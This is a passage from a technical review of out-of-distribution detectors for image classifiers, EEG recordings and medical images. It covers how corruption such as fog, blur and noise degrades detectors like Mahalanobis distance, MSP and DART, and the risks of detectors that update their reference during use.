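A fivefold rise means the detector missed about half of the VOC12 photographs and over a third of the ImageNet ones. Noise, by contrast, tended to make novel images easier to catch. This may be because the detector added up distances from several layers. Early layers respond to fine detail, which noise adds and blur removes.

Song and colleagues also tested ODIN, which stores no training statistics. It changes each input slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, shrinks the gaps between the logits and then takes the maximum softmax probability (MSP). ODIN's misses varied widely with the type of corruption too, so the problem was not limited to detectors that store training statistics.

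### Nineteen detectors on corrupted ImageNet

Researchers who adapt classifiers to new conditions had already begun to corrupt both known and novel images. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) introduced copies of two novel-image datasets corrupted at the highest severity, and *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the same design.

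Lee and colleagues used this design to compare 19 existing detectors with their own method, DART, which updates its reference from incoming images. Their main backbone was RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each batch contained 100 known and 100 novel images with the same corruption. The table gives AUROC averaged over five collections of novel images and, for the corrupted images, also over 15 corruptions. OODD keeps one dictionary of training features and another that it updates with incoming images.

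| Detector | Training statistics | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| MaxLogit | No | 86.4% | 75.7% |
| Energy | No | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ASH | No | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| ODIN | No | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| OODD | Yes | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| ReAct | Yes | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | Yes | 90.5% | 62.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 75.9% | 37.8% |
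| ViM | Yes | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 80.6% | 26.3% |

The eight detectors that don't use training statistics averaged 81.9% on clean images and 76.9% on corrupted ones. The eleven that do fell from 83.6% to 50.5%. An engineer choosing by the clean results would have picked the relative Mahalanobis distance, the best of the 19, which performed close to chance on corrupted images.

Even the better group was unreliable. At a threshold that let 95% of the corrupted known images pass, MSP missed 71.6% of the novel ones and ODIN missed 59.3%. These figures are also favorable to the detectors, because each threshold came from the corrupted known images, which an operator would not normally have in advance.

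### What a score below 50% means

At 26.3%, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than chance, usually ranking known images as more unfamiliar than novel ones. When set to pass 95% of known images, it missed 97.8% of novel ones, while a random detector would miss 95%.

When the AUROC is far below 50%, the detector's scores still contain information, because reversing them would raise it to 73.7%. But the reversed scores would be right only 19.4% of the time on clean images, so an operator would need to know exactly when conditions had become bad enough to switch.

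Lee and colleagues suggest that the training statistics no longer match the corrupted images. That explains a fall towards 50%, where the stored statistics have become useless, but a detector falls well below 50% only if it consistently ranks novel images as more familiar than known ones. A shift shared by both kinds of image can cause this by moving known images away from the stored mean and novel ones towards it, as fog did in the fox and badger example.

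Song and colleagues' results fit this account, since blurring novel photographs made the Mahalanobis detector classify many of them as familiar. A comparison with the ImageNet-OOD test also fits. The Mahalanobis detector scored 43.6% on that test and MSP scored 55.5%, and when Lee and colleagues corrupted the novel images too, Mahalanobis scored lower and MSP higher. The two tests used different networks and novel images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

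### Short feature vectors

The best-supported explanation for the reversed Mahalanobis scores is that short feature vectors can make the detector score an image as familiar, as Müller and Hein showed with SwinV2-B. They attribute the detector's failures on plain images, such as a single colour, to the same cause, because these images often produce little activity in the network and therefore short feature vectors.

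Corruption can shorten features too. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, rotated images or added noise to them and measured how strongly the signal passed from one layer to the next. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of one layer and $W$ the weights of the next, they computed

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{altered}}\lVert W\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\lVert W\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

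In the later layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this ratio fell as the images became less like the training data. The features of training images lie mostly in directions that the next layer's weights respond to. Altering the images moves their features partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal.

When little signal is left, the output depends mainly on constants inside the network. The class probabilities then move towards the class frequencies in the training data, so confidence is low. Shorter features can therefore make an image score as less familiar under MSP but more familiar under the Mahalanobis detector.

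A simple calculation shows how this could reverse the order. Suppose the features of a class are Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, and let $m^2$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean to zero. If a corruption multiplies every feature of a known image by $t$, its average squared distance from the class mean becomes

$$t^2d+(1-t)^2m^2$$

A novel image has some extra deviation. If this adds $n$ to the squared distance at full length, in a direction unrelated to the class mean, the average for novel images is

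$$t^2(d+n)+(1-t)^2m^2$$

If $d=1000$, $m^2=400$ and $n=600$, clean known images average 1,000 and clean novel ones average 1,600, so the novel images correctly score higher. If corruption shortens the known feature vectors by 10% and the novel ones by 40%, the averages become 814 and 640, and the novel images look more familiar than the known ones. Dividing each feature vector by its length would remove the factor $t$ and undo the reversal.

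Lee and colleagues' results for individual novel collections match the pattern this explanation predicts. The table gives AUROC on corrupted images with RegNetY. ImageNet-O contains objects outside ImageNet's classes, Places and SUN contain scenes, and iNaturalist contains nature photographs.

| Novel images | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 62.2% | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| Textures | 72.9% | 29.3% | 26.4% |
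| Places | 73.1% | 25.7% | 21.2% |
| SUN | 73.7% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| iNaturalist | 82.3% | 18.9% | 14.5% |

The more easily MSP detected a collection as novel, the more strongly the other two detectors misclassified it as known. Five collections are too few to be sure, but the two kinds of score are probably failing for related reasons.

Normalising the features gives more direct evidence. It raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on corrupted images from 26.3% to 62.0% with RegNetY and from 22.2% to 75.9% with a ResNet-50. However, normalising also makes the features fit the Gaussian formula better, so some of the gain may not come from removing the effect of length. Müller and Hein also caution that novel images don't have shorter features on every network.

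The length of the feature vectors cannot explain the nearest-neighbour result, because that detector normalises its features. It still scored 37.8% on corrupted images with RegNetY, so corruption must also have changed the vectors' directions. The detector was already weak with RegNetY on clean images, scoring 75.9%. With the ResNet-50, it scored 58.8% on corrupted images.

Differences between the image collections may also have contributed. With the ResNet-50, ODIN's AUROC on iNaturalist was 51.1% when all images were clean and 92.2% when all were corrupted. Corruption cannot have added information about what the pictures showed, but it may have affected the two collections unequally, for example if they already differed in size or sharpness, since a blur of fixed width removes more detail from a small picture. The 2023 study of test-time adaptation resized its ImageNet-O images to match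 its known images.

### The same test on other backbones

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more networks, and the division between the two groups of detectors mostly disappeared. The table shows AUROC on corrupted images, with ImageNet as the known data for the first two networks and CIFAR-100 for the other three. NNGuide combines closeness to stored training features with the classifier's confidence. CoRP normalises the features and measures how poorly the main directions of the training data reproduce them.

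| Detector | RegNetY | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet | ViT-Tiny | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.8% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 57.0% | 63.4% |
| ODIN | 80.0% | 86.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 26.3% | 22.2% | 59.2% | 32.4% | 33.1% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 62.0% | 75.9% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 69.8% |
| ViM | 30.3% | 21.0% | 62.9% | 58.8% | 45.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 37.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% | 56.8% | 64.9% |
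| NNGuide | 71.1% | 78.1% | 62.2% | 61.2% | 73.4% |
| CoRP | 48.0% | 77.5% | 68.4% | 59.9% | 63.7% |
| OODD | 73.7% | 84.3% | 83.6% | 72.4% | 53.8% |

The normalised Mahalanobis distance and NNGuide both depend on training statistics, and both beat MSP on every network except RegNetY. The plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on all five networks. The evidence against the plain Mahalanobis distance is therefore much stronger than the evidence against training statistics in general.

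With ResNet-50, the choice of formula mattered much more on corrupted images than on clean ones. The plain Mahalanobis distance scored 89.0% on clean images and the normalised one 92.9%, but on corrupted images the gap between them grew from 3.9 points to 54. NNGuide, CoRP and OODD beat every detector without training statistics on corrupted images except ODIN, which had scored only 73.2% on clean images.

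That 89.0% is far above the 63.6% that Yang, Kim and Bahk measured in *CORE* for the plain distance on a ResNet-50. The difference could come from the training recipe, the novel images or the number of stored training images.

With the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the two groups were about equal. The detectors without training statistics averaged 62.5% and those with them 65.3%, or 63.4% excluding OODD. OODD had the highest AUROC, ahead of DART's 77.7%. The gap may be smaller partly because this network was trained with AugMix, which makes features less sensitive to corruption. But AugMix is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nearest neighbours also matched MSP on the two transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-T, for which Lee and colleagues describe only ordinary fine-tuning.

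The plain Mahalanobis detector scored poorly on these transformers even with clean images, at 35.6% with ViT-Tiny and 41.1% with Swin-T, so its low scores had little to do with corruption. Normalising the features raised the clean-image scores to 87.1% and 91.5%. An engineer could have learned from a single test on clean images not to use the plain distance with either transformer, but no clean test would have revealed the problem with the ResNet-50.

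A stored training reference can be useful when a detector combines it with information from current inputs, as OODD does. OODD was the best of the 19 existing detectors on the wide ResNet and ViT-Tiny, but it fell to 53.8% with Swin-T, so updating the reference doesn't guarantee good performance either.

Lee and colleagues also tested four detectors on CLIP, the network trained on images and captions. The simplest, MCM, compares an image with the names of the known classes and treats a poor match as a sign of novelty. Corruption lowered its AUROC from 96.4% to 81.4%, and the other three fell to between 77.1% and 84.2%. All four did much better on corrupted images than MSP did on the ImageNet classifiers. One plausible reason is that CLIP was pretrained on a much wider range of pictures, though it also differs from the classifiers in architecture and training task.

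### How far the results apply

The test applied every corruption at the highest of five severities. Camera images more often contain a little noise or thin mist, and the averages do not show how quickly the scores fall between clean images and the worst case. The averages also combine 15 corruptions, which can hide large differences between one corruption and another. Operators who know which corruption to expect would learn more from testing that one at several severities.

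Two studies that varied the intensity of corruption found smaller effects. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports that Gaussian noise and most types of blur had little effect on a CLIP detector when both known and novel images were corrupted. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced performance more at high intensity. This detector also compared images with labels outside the known classes, which may have made it more robust than MCM.

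*ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a large collection of industrial images and tests detectors on them with five levels of Gaussian noise. Performance generally fell as the noise increased, but at the two highest levels nearest neighbours became better at detecting the novel images that differed most from the known ones. A detector with stored features could therefore remain useful in noisy images on a sorting line where the likely foreign objects look nothing like the product.

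Lee and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a rival detector that needs no training data. They chose the settings for the other detectors, and some of those settings may have suited RegNetY badly. On clean images, for example, ReAct scored 70.7%, while energy, which doesn't use ReAct's cap on the features, scored 85.5%. But they also published, in their appendix, the results that most weaken the case against training statistics.

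Photographs taken with real cameras provide some support for the main finding. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which shares an author with the 2026 test, describes ImageNet pictures captured again under different lighting and camera settings. Detectors had to flag the images that the classifier got wrong. ViM accepted many of these as familiar, and MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently did better. When the task was to find new classes, ViM was the best of the five detectors tested.

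## Detectors that update their reference during use

If a stored reference fails because it was computed from clean images, a detector could compute a new one from the incoming images. Updating batch-normalisation averages in this way helped many classifiers on ImageNet-C. Detection is harder because the incoming images are unlabelled and include the novel ones the detector is meant to find. The detector has to estimate which images are known, compute averages from those images, and then use the averages to revise its estimate.

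Lee and colleagues proposed DART (Discriminative Axis Real-time Tracker) alongside their 2026 test. It updates its reference during use and uses no training statistics. DART beat all 19 existing detectors on corrupted ImageNet. However, it needs batches with many novel inputs of only a few kinds, and the novel and known inputs must have the same corruption.

### How DART works

DART keeps two averages of the features in each layer it reads, one for inputs it takes to be known and one for those it takes to be novel. To form them, it computes the MSP of every image in the first batch and splits the batch at a threshold. It chooses the threshold by Otsu's method, which tries every possible value $\tau$ and keeps the one that makes the two groups' scores least spread out:

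$$\sigma^2_{\text{within}}(\tau)=\omega_0\sigma_0^2+\omega_1\sigma_1^2$$

Here $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of images on each side of the threshold, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances of those images' scores. Otsu's method would split confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.35 between 0.85 and 0.40. But it always finds two groups, so it would also split five fox images with confidences of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78, and DART would count the last two as novel.

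From the second batch on, DART ignores MSP and scores each image by its distance to the two averages. If $\bar p_K$ is the known average and $\bar p_N$ the novel one, the relative distance score is

$$\mathrm{RDS}(z)=1-\frac{\lVert z-\bar p_K\rVert}{\lVert z-\bar p_K\rVert+\lVert z-\bar p_N\rVert}$$

The score is 1 at the known average and 0 at the novel one. Otsu's method then splits the batch again, this time on these scores. DART drops images unusually far from their group's average (more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile of distances) and averages the rest to get $\hat p_t$. Finally it moves each stored average a fifth of the way towards the new one:

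$$\bar p_t=0.8\,\bar p_{t-1}+0.2\,\hat p_t$$

An old average loses half its weight in about three batches, so DART can follow a change in the weather quickly.

Suppose that in the earlier fog example the known average is (4, 0.4) and the novel average is (0.8, 0.1). The foggy fox at (4.5, 0.45) scores 0.88 and the foggy badger at (1, 0.1) scores 0.06, which is the right order. The clear-weather averages would give 0.85 and 0.13, also in the right order, because plain distance does not magnify the narrow second feature as the Mahalanobis distance does. Some of DART's robustness may therefore come from its distance formula and its use of a novel average rather than from the updating.

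Early mistakes can leave DART's known and novel averages reversed, and later batches then preserve the error. Every tenth batch, DART uses MSP to form a fresh estimate of the known average. It swaps the two averages if the known one is more than twice as far from this estimate as the novel one and its direction is also less similar to the estimate's. On corrupted CIFAR-100, this check raised the mean AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

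DART's final score is the mean of the relative distance scores from several layers. On CIFAR-100, noise damaged the later layers most, while motion blur and brightness changes did more damage to the earlier ones. Averaging the layers gave steadier results than using any single layer. This is useful because an operator rarely knows in advance which corruption to expect.

### Results on corrupted images

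On corrupted ImageNet with the RegNetY network, DART averaged an AUROC of 89.1% and an FPR95 of 19.2%. ODIN, the best fixed detector, averaged 80.0% and 59.3%. The averages include one weak result, on ImageNet-O.

| Novel images | DART, clean | DART, corrupted | ODIN, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 99.8% | 66.6% | 59.9% |
| Places | 96.3% | 93.0% | 83.7% |
| SUN | 90.9% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
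| iNaturalist | 95.3% | 93.2% | 88.0% |
| Textures | 98.4% | 99.4% | 83.9% |

DART separated clean ImageNet-O pictures from ImageNet almost perfectly, while MSP scored only 83.0%. A multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector also did very well on the clean pictures, at 97.8%, but, like DART, it did much worse under corruption, scoring 58.8%. Both detectors use early layers, which respond to texture and sharpness, so they may have detected differences in how the two collections were made, which heavy corruption then hid. Pictures from a single camera would not differ in this way.

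In another experiment, DART readily separated images by quality. Lee and colleagues corrupted the known and novel images at different severities. When the known images had severity 1 or 3, AUROC was above 99% whatever the severity of the novel ones. When the known images had severity 5 and the novel ones severity 1 or 3, AUROC fell to 0.3% and 0.4%, respectively. DART still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it scored the known images as more novel than the novel ones. The swap check probably failed because MSP was lower for the badly degraded known images than for the mildly degraded novel ones.

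Lee and colleagues consider such a mismatch unlikely among objects in the same scene. But fog hides a distant fox more than a nearby badger, so a wildlife camera could produce a milder mismatch.

Reversals may also explain why DART sometimes does better than another detector on one measure and worse on the other. With the ViT-Tiny transformer on corrupted CIFAR-100, DART had a lower AUROC than OODD (68.6% versus 72.4%) but missed fewer novel images (44.3% versus 65.6%). A detector can produce this mixed result if it works very well under some corruptions and ranks images backwards under others.

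DART's results were more consistently good on larger networks. With CLIP as the backbone, it reached 96.3% on corrupted images, 12 points above the best alternative. With a ResNet-50, it reached 88.0% when it used MSP to label the first batch and 93.8% when it used ODIN, so the quality of the first labels still matters after many updates.

Lee and colleagues set a new threshold for each batch using that batch's known images, so the FPR95 figures make both DART and the fixed detectors look better than they are.

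### RTL, OODD and dynamic covariance calibration

Other detectors change less of the reference. RTL (robust test-time linear method) starts from an existing score such as MSP and smooths it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build on the observation that such scores are roughly a linear function of the features, which *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had already put to use. They fit a linear regression to the incoming images and replace each image's score with the fitted value. If the rows of $Z$ hold the features and $S$ holds the original scores, then

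$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top Z)^{\dagger}Z^\top S,\qquad s_{\text{new}}=z^\top\hat\beta$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when there are fewer images than features. Images with similar features get similar scores, so a single overconfident prediction does less harm. On clean ImageNet, RTL raised the AUROC of MSP from 79.3% to 86.7%.

Fan and colleagues prove that the regression can recover the correct order if the errors in the original scores are modest, independent and zero on average. Fog that lowers the classifier's confidence in every fox breaks this assumption, and a regression fitted to those scores could reproduce the error. In Lee and colleagues' tests on corrupted ImageNet, RTL improved on MSP by 5.5 points with RegNetY and 6.6 points with the ResNet-50, but on corrupted CIFAR-100 it improved by less than one point.

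When images arrive in batches, RTL adds each batch to running totals of $Z^\top Z$ and $Z^\top S$. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 83.3% with batches of 32, close to the 84.5% it reached with all the data at once. But because the totals never discard old batches, the first foggy batch after 1,000 batches in clear weather would make up only a thousandth of the data used in the regression.

Of OODD's two dictionaries, only the one for novel inputs changes during use. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, store features of the training images, using the crop of each image that the classifier labels most confidently and keeping the top half of each class. During use, a queue collects the features of the inputs that look least like this store. Once the queue is full, a new input enters only if it looks more novel than the least novel entry, which it replaces. The score compares the two collections:

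$$S(z)=\cos\!\left(z,k^{\text{known}}_{(K)}\right)-\cos\!\left(z,k^{\text{novel}}_{(5)}\right)$$

Here $k^{\text{known}}_{(K)}$ is the $K$-th most similar stored training feature, with $K=100$ for ImageNet, and $k^{\text{novel}}_{(5)}$ is the fifth most similar entry among the novel ones. A low score marks an input as novel. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, OODD reached an AUROC of 93.6% on distant novel images, compared with 82.4% for the nearest-neighbour detector. On novel images closer to the known classes, the gain was only 1.9 points.

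Corruption could cause this queue to make detection worse. If fog moves the features of fox images away from the clean store, those images may enter the queue as novel. Later images of foxes in fog will resemble them, so the detector may wrongly flag those too. This may partly explain why OODD's results on corrupted images varied so much between networks.

Dynamic covariance calibration adjusts the Mahalanobis distance for one input at a time. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* normalises the features and takes their component $r$ in the directions where training images vary least. It then subtracts $rr^\top$ from the stored covariance before computing the distance to each class mean. A standard matrix identity gives the result:

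$$d^2=(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-\frac{\left((z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}r\right)^2}{r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r-1}$$

The paper reports that $r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r$ is far above 1 in practice, so the last term lowers the distance, although the paper describes the adjustment as making the distance more sensitive along $r$. In effect, the correction discounts part of the deviation in the narrow directions, which make the plain Mahalanobis distance fragile in fog.

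On clean ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the full method reached an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 82.5% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance. With a vision transformer, it reached 94.3%, compared with 92.5%. The paper includes no tests on corrupted images. The method also keeps the class means fixed at their training values, so a large shift in the features could still cause false alarms.

| Detector | Kept from training | Changed during use | Inputs needed at once |
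|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Nothing | Known and novel averages in each layer | 200 in the main tests |
| RTL | Nothing | Regression from features to a base score | 32 or more in the online tests |
| OODD | Features of confident training crops | Queue of novel-looking features | 512 in its own tests |
| Dynamic covariance calibration | Class means, covariance, low-variance directions | Covariance, for the current input only | 1 |

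Memory use also differs greatly. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DART stores 0.04 megabytes, RTL stores 17 megabytes, and OODD stores 5.3 gigabytes, most of it training features. Of the three, only DART and RTL could run on a device without access to the training data.

### When novel inputs are rare or varied

DART's main tests use an even mix of known and novel images, which few deployed systems would see, so Lee and colleagues varied the mix with a ResNet-50, using iNaturalist as the novel data. AUROC was 96.5% when half the images were novel, 93.9% when a fifth were, and 70.3% when a tenth were. When a batch has few novel images, Otsu's method may split the known ones instead, and DART then computes its novel average from unusual known images.

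Lee and colleagues largely solved the problem by starting from better averages. They first ran five batches with equal numbers of known and novel images, then moved the averages by only 5% per batch.

| Share of novel inputs | AUROC, standard DART | AUROC, balanced start and slow updates | FPR95, balanced start and slow updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.3% | 96.2% | 14.0% |
| 5% | – | 95.3% | 17.0% |
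| 1% | – | 89.2% | 30.2% |

The five batches contain 500 novel images. DART doesn't need their labels, but someone has to arrange a stream in which half the images are novel, and the novel images should resemble those that will appear later. Slower updates also have a drawback, since an old average now takes about 14 batches to lose half its weight.

Even with the improved result at 1%, the detector would produce many false alarms. At a threshold that passes 95% of known images, it would catch about 70% of the novel ones, and only one alarm in eight would be real. In the wildlife camera example, one picture in a thousand is novel, so four out of five batches of 200 would contain no novel animal.

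RTL is less sensitive to how rare novel images are because it doesn't divide the images into two groups. *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that RTL improved MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 7.7 points when 10% of images were novel, but the gain disappeared when 90% were. RTL does need many images in total. With 100 known and 20 novel images, it changed nothing on CIFAR-100 because the network's 128 features let the regression reproduce all 120 original scores exactly. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so RTL would need more than ten batches of 200 images to smooth the scores.

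Yang and colleagues tested OODD's start-up with 100 novel images among 10,000 known ones. When the queue started empty, AUROC fluctuated over the first few batches and then settled. Filling the queue beforehand with unconvincing crops of training images, such as patches of background, gave the most stable start. But the standard queue for ImageNet holds 2,048 entries. If one image in a thousand were novel, about two million images would have to arrive before novel ones could fill it. Until then, known images or training crops would occupy the remaining places.

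DART also has trouble when the novel images are varied. Its AUROC on the ResNet-50 stayed above 91% with two sources of novel images in each batch, but fell to 68.1% with all five. DART keeps only one average for all novel images. If badgers lie on one side of the foxes in feature space and parked cars on the other, the average of the badgers and cars can fall among the foxes.

Lee and colleagues argue that a real system sees a limited range of novel things, since a car's camera may meet an unknown vehicle but not a medical scan. That is reasonable for a fixed camera over a few hours, but over a year it might record hikers, livestock, vehicles and several new species. Mixing corruptions did less harm than mixing novel sources. With all 15 corruptions in each batch, DART scored 92.7%, although ODIN scored 92.2% without updating anything.

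DART can also process one image at a time if it first receives a small balanced set of images. It then assigns each new image to the nearer of its two averages and updates only that average. After starting with 20 clean images, it scored 93.7% on iNaturalist but 68.7% on Places, compared with 95.3% and 96.3% when it processed images in batches.

### How lasting novelty can become normal

A detector that updates its reference with the inputs it accepts can learn to accept inputs it should flag. Suppose that in a wildlife camera's pictures, foxes average 4 on some feature and badgers average 1, and a monitor accepts any picture within 2 of its running average. The average starts near 4, so the monitor flags typical badgers at first. Then badgers move in near the camera, and a few unusual ones are accepted and lower the average. If badgers came to make up a third of the accepted pictures, the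 average would fall to 3, and a typical badger would be right at the threshold. More badgers would then be accepted, lowering the average further. If they reached half of the accepted pictures, the average would be 2.5, equally far from a typical fox and a typical badger.

DART can assign badgers to its novel average instead of the known one, which slows this process. But it relies only on MSP to determine which group is known and which is novel. If the classifier confidently labels badgers as foxes, DART puts them in the known group in the first batch. The swap check relies on the same confidence, so it provides no basis for correcting the error.

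There is little evidence on how detectors behave over long periods. In one of DART's test streams, the line between its two averages came to point in nearly the same direction as the line between the true averages and stayed that way, so early mistakes did not build up. DART also recovered after abrupt changes in the source of novel images. But a standard test stream had 100 batches, or 20,000 images, which the hypothetical camera network collects in half an hour. None of these experiments tested whether a detector would still flag a new species after months of seeing it.

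OODD protects against absorption by keeping its known store fixed, so novel images cannot enter it however often they appear. But Yang and colleagues found that a very large queue took in known images and made detection worse. Earlier novel images can also crowd out later ones. OODD detected textures with an AUROC of 91.8% when they were the first novel images to arrive, and 86.3% when they came after scenes and house numbers. Without the queue, the AUROC was 83.7%.

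Dynamic covariance calibration avoids the problem because it discards each correction before the next input arrives. For the same reason, it does not improve over a long run of foggy images.

Filtering and slow updates reduce the risk but don't remove it. Dropping outliers before averaging raised DART's AUROC on corrupted images from 86.1% to 88.0%, but if badgers form a large, compact part of the known group, they are no longer outliers and the filter would keep them. An operator could also keep a frozen copy of the original averages and stop the updates if the current averages move too far from it. That would catch slow absorption, but heavy fog would also stop the updates. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at a sample of recent pictures from both groups, including those the detector passed.

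## Medical images and brain recordings, where the corruption should raise an alarm

A detector that updates its reference could also come to accept a lasting fault, such as brain recordings made with electrodes in the wrong sockets. Hospitals want an alarm for such a fault because it can cause a wrong diagnosis even though no new disease has appeared. Researchers who test detectors for such settings usually assume that the detector should flag altered inputs.

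The sensitivity to appearance that caused false alarms on the wildlife camera can be useful when corruption should raise an alarm. The Mahalanobis distance and similar detectors have done very well at detecting images from a new slide scanner. Their results on brain recordings have been less consistent, and on small corrupted photographs they have done no better than output-based scores.

### Faults in brain recordings

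Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained classifiers on recordings from two hospitals. The first collection covers more than 2,300 people, and its classifier distinguishes normal recordings from abnormal ones. The second covers 1,122 people, and its classifier distinguishes between normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Both classifiers take two-second segments with 19 channels and 100 samples per second. Bomatter and Gouk altered the test segments in five ways, with three settings each.

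| Alteration | What it imitates | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | A recorder with a higher sampling rate | 125, 150 or 200 Hz |
| Channel shuffle | Electrodes in the wrong sockets | 10%, 50% or 100% of channels |
| Re-referencing | Voltages measured against different electrodes | Top of the head, both temples, or neighbouring pairs |
| High-pass filter | Preprocessing that removes slow activity | Below 2, 4 or 8 Hz |
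| Low-pass filter | Preprocessing that removes fast activity | Above 45, 30 or 15 Hz |

Resampling distorts a recording's time scale. A recording made at 200 Hz has twice as many samples per second as the classifier is built for, so a rhythm of 10 cycles per second looks like one of 5.

Bomatter and Gouk estimated the Mahalanobis detector's class means and shared covariance from unaltered validation recordings instead of the training set. The table gives AUROC at the first hospital for the strongest setting of each alteration. For re-referencing, the new reference is the electrode at the top of the head.

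| Alteration | MSP | Energy | ASH | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 38.3% | 45.1% | 52.2% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Channel shuffle | 52.6% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 77.5% | 94.2% |
| Re-referencing | 51.7% | 43.5% | 59.7% | 85.1% | 99.8% |
| High-pass filter | 44.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 28.5% | 87.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 51.1% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 99.0% |

On the first three alterations, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP, energy, ODIN and ASH in 16 of the 18 comparisons across both hospitals. ASH beat it by less than two points in the other two, both on resampled recordings at the second hospital. The largest gap was also at the second hospital, where Mahalanobis reached 92.5% and MSP 28.1% when the reference moved to the top of the head. The classifier was therefore usually more confident about the altered recordings than about the correct ones.

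High-pass filtering reversed the result. Mahalanobis scored below 50% at every setting and got worse as the filter removed more, falling to 15.3% at the second hospital. Short feature vectors may be the cause, as they may have been on corrupted ImageNet, because removing slow activity weakens the signal. The energy score, which rates inputs with small logits as unfamiliar, improved as the filter got stronger, which fits this explanation. But Bomatter and Gouk did not measure the length of the features or try normalising them.

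With low-pass filtering, Mahalanobis stayed between 50% and 54%. The classifier may make little use of fast activity, in which case its features would hardly change when a filter removes it.

SITN avoids this limit because it doesn't use the classifier. Bomatter and Gouk had introduced it with a third author in *The Signal in the Noise*. A separate network learns to turn random noise into EEG recordings. For a new recording, the detector runs this network backwards and checks whether the result looks like the noise used in training. SITN beat the Mahalanobis distance in every setting at both hospitals, although it reached only about 60% on the mildest high-pass filter. SITN also learns from training data what normal recordings look like, so comparing new inputs with old ones can't by itself explain the Mahalanobis detector's failures.

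### Catching the fault and catching the mistake

Bomatter and Gouk also measured how useful an alarm would be to a clinic. The classifier at the first hospital was right on 80.5% of unaltered segments, but on only 67.5% of an equal mix of unaltered segments and copies resampled at 200 Hz. It must therefore have been right on about 54.5% of the copies, which is close to guessing between two labels.

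They then let the classifier withhold its answer when SITN raised an alarm, when its calibrated confidence was below 60%, or in either case.

| Rule for withholding | Answered, unaltered only | Accuracy | Answered, mixed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN alarm | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

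The shares imply that the confidence rule let through about 90% of the resampled segments, a slightly higher rate than for the unaltered ones, while SITN let through about 0.5%. Confidence still better predicted which unaltered segments the classifier would get wrong. A clinic can use both signals because they detect different problems.

A change of hospital or patient is harder to judge than a wrong sampling rate. When trained on the first hospital's recordings, SITN barely separated them from the second's, with an AUROC below 55%. When trained on the second hospital's recordings, it reached 74.0%. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that the larger collection may already include recordings like those in the smaller one. They also tested recordings from nine people who imagined moving their left or right hand, training a classifier on one person and testing it on all nine. Accuracy dropped considerably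 for six of the other eight. MSP gave one of its lowest unfamiliarity scores to a person on whom the classifier did worse than chance.

### A new scanner and the errors of an autoencoder

Detectors built on stored features did much better on medical images. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compared nine of them on tissue slides, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin. The backbone was a general-purpose vision transformer with no further training on medical images.

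Their own detector, MaRS (Mahalanobis residual scoring), starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the input is the image's features $z$, and the autoencoder learns only from features of ordinary training images. If $\hat z$ is the rebuilt version, the error is $r=z-\hat z$. MaRS stores the covariance $\Sigma_r$ of these errors on training images and scores a new image by

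$$S(z)=r^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}r$$

The method needs no class labels, which are often scarce or unreliable in medicine. The table gives AUROC. The autoencoder row uses the same network but scores an image by the plain length of $r$.

| Detector | Slides from new scanners | Slides of other tumours and species | Children's X-rays instead of adults' | New type of skin lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
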